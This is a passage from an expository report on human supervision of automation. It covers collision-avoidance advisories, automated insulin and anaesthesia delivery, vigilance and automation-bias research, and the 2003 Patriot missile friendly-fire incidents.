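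Pilots follow some types of RA much more often than others. In the lenient method's overall totals, they correctly followed 62% to 69% of level-off RAs. They correctly followed only 31% of the 270 RAs to climb or descend. Of the 38 crews in level flight when they received a climb or descend RA, 24 made no measurable response within eight seconds. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb RA after eight seconds, none was following it at 12 seconds, though the RA had ended by then for 13 of them.

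The consequences are clearest in the closest encounters, where the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. When pilots followed a climb RA, the average vertical gap was 625 feet. When they did not respond, it was 297 feet, and in one case only 24. For descend RAs, the average was 393 feet when pilots followed them and 250 feet when they did not respond. These averages come from very few cases, including just two climb RAs that pilots followed, so they only roughly indicate how much compliance helps.

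Coordination also fails if the equipment is switched off or broken. In a 14-day sample, 1.4% of airline flights had no working TCAS for at least five minutes. On another 0.6%, TCAS was in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no RAs. The study suggests that most of these crews had selected the wrong setting. Other aircraft can still receive RAs against such an aircraft, but the two units cannot coordinate a manoeuvre.

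### Why pilots hold back

The radar study did not investigate pilots' reasons for not following RAs, but a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries suggests some. EUROCONTROL, which ran the survey with the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that pilots had not followed 15% of RAs. In 45% of these cases, the main reason was that they could see the other aircraft. The 15% figure is much lower than the radar study's rate of non-compliance, perhaps because pilots who respond late or weakly still remember having followed the RA.

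Seeing another aircraft is a poor reason to ignore a resolution advisory (RA), because that aircraft may not be the one that triggered it. FlightGlobal reports that the international pilots' association warns crews against assuming that it is. Visual contact also cannot explain all the failures to follow RAs. Other aircraft are harder to see at high altitude, where they approach faster, yet Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance there too. By the strict method, pilots correctly followed only 4 of the 28 climb RAs above 29,000 feet.

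Level-off RAs made up 65% of the total, and pilots have a better reason to doubt some of them. Suppose one aircraft is climbing quickly towards 30,000 feet and another is flying level at 31,000. The first crew know they are about to stop climbing, but TCAS predicts a collision from the aircraft's current path. A pilot who continues to the planned height may therefore pass the other aircraft at a normal distance. In the close encounters the study examined, following a level-off RA made no consistent difference to the distance between the aircraft.

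Here the pilot does have information that TCAS lacks. But the pilot cannot be sure that the other crew will stay at their height, and a habit of delaying could carry over to RAs that matter more. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a way to prevent many of these alerts. If TCAS gives a traffic advisory when an aircraft is close to its planned height, a function called TCAP automatically slows the climb or descent. This makes TCAS less likely to predict a collision and issue an RA.

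The wording of an instruction also matters. Earlier versions of TCAS used the instruction "adjust vertical speed", and crews often adjusted it in the wrong direction. Designers replaced this with "level off", which leaves the pilot less to work out.

### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

Airbus also offers AP/FD TCAS, a function that carries out RAs automatically. It is named after the autopilot and the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer. A traffic advisory prepares the function, and an RA activates it. The autopilot then flies at a vertical speed slightly inside the range that TCAS requires. Once the danger has passed, it heads back towards the original height at 1,000 feet per minute.

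The pilot checks that the aircraft reaches the right vertical speed and can take over at any time. This moves the pilot from in the loop to on the loop, because the manoeuvre goes ahead if the pilot does nothing. Pilots can also switch off the autopilot and follow the flight director by hand, which keeps them in the loop but gives them more precise guidance.

Airbus reports that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories (RAs) on A350 and A380 aircraft. The company analysed more than 130,000 flights but does not give the number of RAs, which are rare, so the percentage may rest on a small sample. It shows that crews were willing to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, but not how accurately the autopilot flew it or how many collisions this prevented.

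The benefit also depends on how many aircraft have the function. Airbus fits it to all new aircraft, but when it published these figures, only slightly more than 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had it switched on. If only one aircraft in an encounter has the function, the other aircraft's pilot must still carry out the instruction by hand. Crews must also practise the manual procedure in case the automatic one fails, and taking over from automation creates further difficulties.

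Some resolution advisories require an aircraft to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude. An automatic climb could look dangerous to a pilot who knows the other aircraft is above, and the pilot might take over and stop it. As long as pilots can intervene, an automatic manoeuvre still depends on them to trust it when it looks wrong.

### Pulling up without approval

Some fighter aircraft have a system that takes control without waiting for the pilot. The US Air Force introduced one, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on the F-16 in 2014. It is meant for pilots who are about to fly into the ground because they have become absorbed in another task, lost their sense of which way is up, or passed out in a hard turn and so cannot respond to a warning or approve an action.

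Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and movement with a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. The system acts only when this escape path is about to come too close to the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

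Fighter pilots often fly low or dive steeply on purpose. If the system pulled up whenever the ground was near, it would interrupt their work, and they would soon want to turn it off. Its designers therefore made it wait until the last moment, when an alert pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so. They gave first priority to avoiding harm and second to staying out of the pilot's way, with preventing collisions after both. The pilot can also override a recovery with a switch on the control stick.

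On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. The instructor, in another aircraft, called on the student to recover, but it was Auto GCAS that pulled the student's aircraft out of the dive. The student then regained consciousness and took back control.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than TCAS in one respect, because the ground does not move. It can plan an escape from a map and the aircraft's own motion, without relying on another machine or pilot. By 2019, it had saved eight pilots and seven F-16s, according to official accounts, and the total has risen since. Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easiest when the pilot was unconscious.

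## What changes when a medical device treats without waiting for approval?

An automated insulin pump may change a patient's dose every few minutes for years, whereas a fighter aircraft's ground-collision system may never need to act. People with type 1 diabetes can't make enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they need injections or a pump. If the dose is too low, glucose rises, which harms the body over the years and can quickly lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin lowers glucose too far, which can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness.

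### Sensor, algorithm and pump

A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends the readings to an algorithm in the pump or on a phone. The algorithm predicts future glucose levels, accounts for insulin still active from earlier doses, and calculates a new dose. The pump delivers it through a thin tube, and the next readings reflect the result.

An advisory device may use the same readings, but it shows a dose and waits for the patient or a clinician to accept it. A device that requested approval every five minutes would make 288 requests a day, about 96 of them during eight hours of sleep. Advisory systems therefore tend to request approval much less often, such as once a day or once a week.

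The first commercial pump to close part of this loop could only stop insulin delivery. According to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, it sounded an alarm when glucose was low and stopped delivery for up to two hours if the patient did not respond. Its designers let it act without a response because a patient with very low glucose may be unconscious. A false reading could stop insulin that the patient needed, but early studies found only mild rises in glucose afterwards. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of treatment in children and adolescents, reports that such pumps reduce episodes of moderate and severe low glucose, particularly in patients who do not feel the warning signs.

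Later pumps stop insulin when they predict low blood glucose. *Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy* compares one such pump with this function on and off. When researchers raised six people's overnight insulin doses, the participants' lowest glucose averaged 49 mg/dL with the function off and 70 mg/dL with it on. The function made little difference during exercise. The comparison isolates the effect of the automatic stop fairly well, but it doesn't test a stop that waits for approval.

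### Trials against dosing by hand

Most newer systems can also increase insulin. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports the iDCL trial of one such system, Control-IQ. Researchers randomly assigned 112 patients to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and glucose sensor alone. All the patients could see their glucose readings, but those in the second group had to adjust their own doses.

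The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the gain was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Patients using the closed loop also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL. No one in either group had a severe low, in which impaired consciousness leaves the patient needing help.

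The gain was larger at night. Between midnight and 6 a.m., patients using the closed loop spent 76% of the time in range, against 59% for the others, compared with 70% and 59% during the day. Automation may help most when the patient is asleep, but the designers had also programmed the algorithm to aim for lower glucose late in the night, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

The same kind of sensor guided the pump and supplied the trial's main measure, so a sensor error could have affected both. This is less of a concern because HbA1c, a separate blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, ended 0.33 percentage points lower with the closed loop than without it.

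Other trials found similar or larger gains. The table adds a 2023 trial in young children, described in *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, and two sets of pooled results. One set comes from *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*. The other covers type 2 diabetes and comes from *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026).

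| Patients | Trials | Compared with | Extra time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 people aged 14 to 71, type 1 | 1 (iDCL) | Pump and sensor | 11 points (2.6 hours a day) |
| 102 children aged 2 to 5, type 1 | 1 | Pump or injections, with a sensor | 12.4 points (3 hours a day) |
| People of all ages, type 1 | 7, pooled | Standard insulin therapy | 11.75 points (2.8 hours a day) |
| 786 adults, type 2 | 10, pooled | Conventional insulin delivery | 22 points (5.3 hours a day) |

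The first three rows may overlap, because they all concern Control-IQ. Daytime lows did not change significantly in the seven pooled trials, so the extra time in range came mostly from fewer highs.

*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a six-month trial at 32 centres in North America, Europe and New Zealand. Among patients who began with high HbA1c, automated delivery lowered it by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. Among the rest, it reduced the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points, or about 69 minutes a day. But none of the patients who injected had a pump, and some had no continuous sensor, so part of the benefit may have come from better equipment.

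Severe lows are too rare for most of these trials to measure well. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* followed users for 12 months and found lower rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis than in historical records. It had no randomised comparison group, so these users may simply have been at lower risk.

These trials give good evidence that closed-loop control works better than patients dosing by hand. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from removing approval, because the closed-loop groups also gained an algorithm that calculates and adjusts doses around the clock. To separate these effects, a trial would have to give two groups the same algorithm and pump but require approval in only one. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a planned trial of 244 people with type 2 diabetes that will again compare closed-loop control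 with standard insulin therapy.

### Algorithms that wait for approval

Trials of advisory systems come closer to testing the effect of requiring approval, although most involve injections. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) gave 84 adults a phone app that calculated their mealtime doses. For half of them, an algorithm also recommended changes to their insulin settings each week. Over 12 weeks, HbA1c fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the recommendations and to 8.5% without them. Time in range did not differ between the groups, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia.

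If the algorithm's changes added up to more than 30%, a clinician had to approve them before the patient saw them. This happened 50 times, and the clinicians approved every change without edits. Patients overrode 41 of the 504 recommendations, or 8%. The trial doesn't show whether those overrides helped, or whether the clinicians would have caught a bad recommendation.

According to Kobayati and colleagues, three earlier randomised trials of advisory systems for people who inject insulin found no improvement in glucose control. One of them tested InControl Advice in 80 people. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* describes what appears to be the same trial, in which the system gave dosing advice in real time. Brown and colleagues trace Control-IQ, which controls a pump, back to a system called inControl, so it may be related to InControl Advice. But comparing the two can't show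 whether Control-IQ worked better because it didn't have to persuade a patient, since the patients in the advisory trial used injections, which can't match a pump's small and frequent adjustments.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested an algorithm in hospital, with doctors reviewing its insulin dose recommendations each morning. The researchers randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes to this system or to senior doctors who chose the doses themselves. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the algorithm and 73.6% with the senior doctors. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial did show that the algorithm with approval was not worse by more than 6 percentage points, the limit the researchers had set.

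The doctors accepted 752 of the algorithm's 760 recommendations, so the patients' average glucose would probably have been much the same without the review. The review could still have been worthwhile if one of the eight rejected doses was dangerous, but preventing it would barely have changed the average time in range. The review also added little delay, because the doctors were already making their rounds and each decision covered the next 24 hours. Waiting until morning would matter much more for a pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes.

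### Why pumps ask about meals

Most automated pumps still rely on the user to enter the carbohydrate in a meal, usually before eating. The sensor can't detect a meal until glucose starts to rise, and insulin under the skin acts slowly, so a pump that waits for the rise doses too late. The user is supplying information the pump can't yet measure, rather than approving a dose. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the request for this information is a real question, because different answers lead to different doses.

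Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) report in *Fully closed-loop systems* that all commercial systems still need some meal information for the best results. But users often forget to enter meals or misjudge the carbohydrate, and younger people find it particularly hard to enter meals consistently. In pilot trials, commercial pumps had difficulty controlling glucose when users did not enter meals.

An open-source algorithm called OpenAPS has done better. In the Pancreas4ALL study, 16 adolescents at a camp spent three days entering exact amounts of carbohydrate, three days describing each meal only roughly, and three days entering nothing. On average, their glucose was in range about 80% to 83% of the time in all three conditions. It was below 54 mg/dL about 1% of the time with exact amounts and 0% with the other two methods. Users may sometimes have entered too much carbohydrate and received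 too much insulin, but the study was too small and short to tell.

A longer trial, CLOSE-IT, had adults announce meals for 12 weeks, then randomly assigned them to continue or stop for another 12. Those who stopped spent 66% of their time in the target glucose range at the end of the trial, compared with 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 6.2-point loss to a 1.7-point gain for those who stopped. The results are preliminary, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. Lal and colleagues' review has an author who is also affiliated with OpenAPS.

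On these figures, announcing meals helps only slightly if the algorithm responds fast enough, and more if it doesn't. If the user forgot to announce a meal, a closed-loop pump would still start to respond once glucose rose, whereas a pump waiting for approval would give no extra insulin. OpenAPS users can decide at each meal how much information to enter.

### Automated anaesthesia

Anaesthetists face a similar control problem during surgery. Too little anaesthetic can leave a patient moving or even aware, while too much can cause unstable blood pressure and confusion afterwards. A monitor can estimate the depth of anaesthesia from the brain's electrical activity and report it as the bispectral index, a number that falls as anaesthesia deepens. A closed-loop system uses this number to adjust the drug's flow, while the anaesthetist watches and can take over.

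*Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes pooled results from 17 trials, with 1,898 patients, that compared closed-loop systems with clinicians who adjusted the drug by hand. Automation increased the time patients spent within 10 units of the target by 17.6%. Patients spent less time too deeply anaesthetised and no more time too lightly anaesthetised, and they came off the breathing tube sooner. Total use of propofol, a common anaesthetic, did not differ.

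A trial summarised on Research Square, a website that publishes research papers and summaries, gives some evidence that keeping anaesthesia near a target depth helps patients. The automated group had more adjustments per hour and spent more time at the right depth. On one test of mental ability, patients whose anaesthetists adjusted the drugs by hand scored a point lower after surgery, and the drop was still there three months later. Other mental tests showed no difference between the groups. The trial automated three systems at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

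As with insulin, the comparison is with manual control, not with the same algorithm plus an approval step. But if automation works partly by making more small adjustments, having the anaesthetist approve each one would interrupt them more often while they have other work to do.

### When the equipment fails

Automated pumps still need supervision, because even a good dosing algorithm can't correct every equipment fault. If the tubing blocks or comes loose, glucose rises and the algorithm increases the dose, but none of the extra insulin reaches the patient. Somebody has to replace the tubing, and approving the extra dose would not help.

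In the iDCL trial, a tubing failure caused one case of ketoacidosis in the closed-loop group. That group also reported 13 less serious episodes of high glucose or raised ketones (the acids involved in ketoacidosis), compared with two in the comparison group, which was half the size. Tubing failures caused almost all of these episodes. Brown and colleagues suspect that stricter reporting rules for the experimental pump explain part of the gap, since high ketone readings were no more common in the closed-loop group.

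The software also failed. In March 2019, the researchers suspended closed-loop control after finding an error that sometimes stopped insulin for several hours or caused a wrong dose when delivery restarted. Nobody was seriously harmed, but 33 patients had to manage their own doses for up to four weeks until an update was ready. If each dose had required approval, an attentive patient might have rejected the wrong dose, but the approval step would not have revealed the missing insulin because there would have been no dose to approve.

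Sensors can also be wrong. Kobayati and colleagues compared two types of sensor that some patients wore at the same time, and one gave more low readings and fewer high ones than the other. A pump relying on that sensor might give too little insulin. A finger-prick test can reveal such an error, but the typical closed-loop patient in the iDCL trial did one only about every five days.

*Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) examines how clinicians might supervise an imagined insulin pump in intensive care. In one example, a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, needs tighter glucose control than usual, but the pump does not detect this. A nurse who knows the pump's likely mistakes and can see the reasons for its doses has a chance of noticing the problem.

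In another example, the pump predicts that it will lose control of the patient's glucose and alerts the nurse to take over, showing the doses so far and its forecast. Sujan and colleagues ask whether it should raise the alarm only once it has failed, or much sooner. An early warning gives the nurse time to prepare, but is more likely to concern a problem the pump would have corrected by itself.

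## Why do people grow careless when they supervise automation?

In the hospital insulin trial, doctors accepted nearly all of the algorithm's recommendations. They may have read each one carefully and found nearly all of them right, or they may have stopped reading. To tell the two apart, psychologists give people a task whose errors are known to the researchers in advance and count how many errors people catch. In these experiments, people become less attentive during a long watch and when they have other work. They also follow a machine's advice when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, and they report a smaller share of problems when problems are rare.

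### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, radar observers on aircraft over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips that indicated German submarines. *Workload Transition* reports that these observers, though trained and motivated, missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, a simulated radar display, a pointer moved around a dial in steps, and the observer had to report the occasional double step.

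Mackworth's results, first published in 1948, showed a clear decline after the first half hour, which matches the limit Bainbridge later gave for watching a quiet display. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, includes results from three laboratories that showed observers about 30 signals an hour. In one, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

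Mackworth also tested ways to prevent the decline. Urging people to be attentive made no difference, but a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Short breaks and feedback on missed errors should therefore do more to keep reviewers alert than reminders to concentrate.

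Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a watch. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may see as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting anything, or they may look away or think about something else. In experiments published in 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became worse at telling signals from the background. *The vigilance decrement* notes recent doubts about how much this ability declines, partly because an observer who has stopped looking can produce similar results. This disagreement matters to designers because a clearer display helps people who can't tell a good proposal from a bad one but not people who aren't looking at it.

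These experiments are more like monitoring a system than approving its actions, because the observer isn't told when a signal is due. But frequent approval can be just as dull, according to the programmers who supervise coding agents.

### When errors are rare

In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun tested how the rarity of a target affects its detection. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disc, depending on the condition. When larger discs were rarer, participants detected a smaller share of them but also made fewer false reports. Because false reports also fell, participants seem to have demanded stronger evidence when they had less reason to expect a target, rather than only becoming worse at seeing the difference. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues later found that people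 searching simulated X-ray images of luggage also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

A calculation shows how large this effect can be even for a reviewer who never gets tired. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 proposals and forms an impression of how suspicious each one is. The impressions of good proposals follow a bell curve, and those of wrong proposals follow another of the same width, centred three standard deviations higher. The curves overlap a little, so some wrong proposals look fine and some good ones look suspicious. The reviewer rejects every proposal above a certain threshold. To make as few mistakes as possible in total, the reviewer should set the threshold at this many standard deviations above the average good proposal:

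threshold = 3 ÷ 2 + ln(number of good proposals ÷ number of wrong proposals) ÷ 3

The best threshold rises from 2.23 when the batch contains 100 wrong proposals to 3.26 when it contains only 5, so a proposal has to look much more suspicious before the reviewer rejects it.

| | 100 wrong proposals, threshold 2.23 | 5 wrong proposals, threshold 3.26 | 5 wrong proposals, threshold 2.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
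| Wrong proposals let through | 22 (22%) | 3 (60%) | 1 (22%) |
| Good proposals rejected | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Total mistakes | 34 | 4 | 14 |

The reviewer misses 22% of the errors in the first batch and 60% in the second. Far fewer errors get through in the second batch because the machine made fewer, but the reviewer contributes less to that result. The higher threshold also makes sense only if a missed error and a needless rejection do equal harm. If a missed error does more than about six times as much harm, the reviewer would do better to keep the old threshold and accept the extra rejections.

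This complicates trials in which testers plant wrong proposals among those a reviewer checks. If one proposal in ten is a planted error, reviewers may catch most of the planted errors and still miss most of the machine's own, which might be one in 200. A realistic test has to plant errors about as rarely as the machine makes them, so it needs thousands of proposals to produce a useful result.

### Complacency alongside other work

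Most people who supervise automation have other work to do at the same time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants keep a simulated aircraft on target and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They also had to notice when the automatic system failed. Participants whose system had constant reliability missed more of these failures than those whose system's reliability kept changing.

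When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. They could therefore recognise a failure when they looked for one. When they also had other tasks, they looked less often at a machine that behaved consistently than at one whose reliability kept changing.

The absence of a decline when monitoring was the only task does not necessarily contradict Mackworth, because getting bored during a long watch with one thing to look at is a different problem from neglecting one of several jobs during a busy session. A remedy for one may worsen the other. For example, extra duties might keep a bored reviewer awake, but they also compete with the review. A manager could vary the supervisor's work, or set aside time in which reviewing is the only task. It would not be sensible to make a machine less reliable just to keep its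 supervisor interested.

### Following the machine's mistakes

A machine that offers advice also affects how people use other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without such a machine. Skitka describes the same research more fully in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

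Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission, because the person does nothing when the aid gives no alert. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the map or gauges contradicted. Students committed an error of commission when they followed one, and they followed an average of 3.92, or 65%. Only one student in the group followed none, and 23% followed all six.

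Over all 100 events, the group with the aid scored higher than the group without it. According to the published paper's abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid got wrong. Skitka's averages make it possible to work out where each group gained and lost. The last column of the table shows what the aid would have scored if it had carried out its own instructions, which the experiment did not test.

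| Events | Students alone | Students with the aid | Aid alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 71.9 | 83.0 | 88 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| **Total correct out of 100** | **83.7** | **88.7** | **88** |

With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about 6 fewer on the 12 difficult events it got wrong. Whether it helped depends on which events matter most. If those 12 were engine fires and the rest were routine radio calls, a pilot would be better off without the aid.

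Adding the students to the aid barely changed the total. They corrected nearly half of its 12 mistakes, but responded incorrectly or not at all to about 5 of the 88 events it had handled correctly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the most demanding goal of human oversight as having a person and machine together do better than either alone. The students and the aid met this goal by less than a point. The aid also did not free their attention for other work, since the two groups followed the moving target equally well and found the task equally hard.

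The aid announced 94% of the events correctly, but its users put the figure at 81% on average and underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by almost as much, so blind faith in the machine does not explain their errors. Users who thought the aid made more mistakes were less likely to follow its wrong instructions. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka said that people like to take short cuts. The article also compares the effect to social loafing, in which people work less hard in a group than alone, with the computer as the other member of the group. The comparison fits what users reported about responsibility, but correlations among 39 people can't show that a feeling of shared responsibility caused the errors.

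### Partners, training and experience

Adding a second person may not help. Skitka tested another 144 students with the same kind of aid, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals did. The second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, as a copilot would have other duties, so the experiment doesn't show what a partner with nothing else to do would catch.

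The same experiment tested whether training and reminders reduced errors. Telling students that they had to check the aid's instructions did not reduce errors significantly, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every message. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training. Their errors of omission did not fall. A wrong instruction on the screen at least shows a person what to check, but when the aid misses a problem, no message prompts a check.

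Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They say that both novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice does not cure it. They also say that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Training can still reduce the bias without preventing it, which is compatible with Skitka's result that students who learned about the errors still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

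Experience did not stop pilots from acting on a false fire message in one simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

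### More automation, worse failures

The experiments so far compare people with and without a particular machine. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined data from 18 experiments to study what happens as a machine takes over more of the work. While the machine worked properly, more automation improved performance and reduced workload. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely once the machine began selecting actions as well as analysing information.

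An approval step normally comes after the machine has chosen an action. The machine can instead display its analysis and let the person choose. This should keep the person better prepared for a failure, but it gives up some of the speed and accuracy of a system that works well most of the time.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use experiments like these to predict performance in a complex workplace. They share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they would rather study complex systems directly. Their objection applies most strongly to the exact numbers. Students tested in a cubicle have no colleagues, no career at stake and little knowledge of the machine, so professionals might miss fewer errors, or different ones.

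Much of this question remains open. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings from earlier studies of drivers who supervise a partly automated car. Some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road markedly more when the automation was on. Some found that it left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving. Gaube and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand the conditions in which oversight works.

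### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains how crews came to trust a system that could mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the radar picture more ambiguous, so it is more likely to misidentify what it tracks. The Army first instructed crews not to use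 automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of shooting them down, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds.

According to Hawley, the Army was too confident in automatic mode after that war. It then assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and trained them for less time, mostly in fixed drills. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning that people supervise such systems badly, but could not persuade the Army to change its approach.

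Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Afterwards, commanders wanted a second check before any shot, so they improvised an approval step. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Electromagnetic interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own sensor and found an F-18. The commanders had used the same action to prepare a shot and to approve it, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A separate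 approval button would have avoided that confusion, though the crew might still have approved the shot, since their screens showed an incoming missile.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to believe that the system was reliable. Hawley had argued this for more than a decade and may have been inclined to see the accidents as proof, but one of the lead technical specialists on the investigating team also told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

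The general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when the job is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody should expect a person to do this reliably. He recommends longer training with difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. The Army now teaches crews to question Patriot's identifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happen in tests when events differ from the planned scenario.

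After the second accident, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation. This made another mistaken shot less likely, but a ballistic missile may arrive before the authorisation does. In Hawley's view, the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the delay did no harm that time.

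### Is it careless to check less?

A person who rarely checks a reliable machine may be using their time well. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to complacency research in 2000. A supervisor has many things to look at and can look at only one at a time, so even a perfect supervisor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a machine fails. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often.

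Suppose a check takes one minute and the machine fails once in 100 hours on average. A failure lasts until someone notices it, and wastes 30 minutes of work for every minute it lasts. Frequent checks take up time, while infrequent ones let failures go on for longer. The total loss is smallest at this interval:

best interval = √(2 × time per check × average time between failures ÷ loss per minute of failure)

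With these numbers, the supervisor should check every 20 minutes. If the machine improves and fails only once in 10,000 hours, the best interval is 200 minutes. The supervisor will then take 100 minutes on average to notice a failure, instead of 10, but has done nothing wrong. If each minute of failure on the improved machine does 100 times as much harm, the supervisor should go back to checking every 20 minutes, even if that is dull.

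This argument excuses some of the mistakes in Skitka's experiment better than others. A gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so to be sure of catching every event the aid missed, students had to check all the gauges at least every ten seconds while steering with the joystick. Since the aid announced 94% of events, some students may reasonably have decided to concentrate on steering. Students who followed wrong instructions are harder to excuse. The aid had just told them which gauge or map position to look at, and a glance would have shown that the instruction was wrong. They also believed that nearly a fifth of the aid's instructions were wrong.

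An approver can choose how closely to read each request, but not when it arrives. If a proper check takes ten minutes and one proposal in 200 is wrong, finding each error takes at least 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. That may be worthwhile for a large payment or a dose of a dangerous drug, but not for an order of office paper. The approver spends the time, but a patient or customer usually suffers the harm if an error is missed. Skimming to get through the day's work may therefore be sensible for the approver but bad for everyone who depends on the check.

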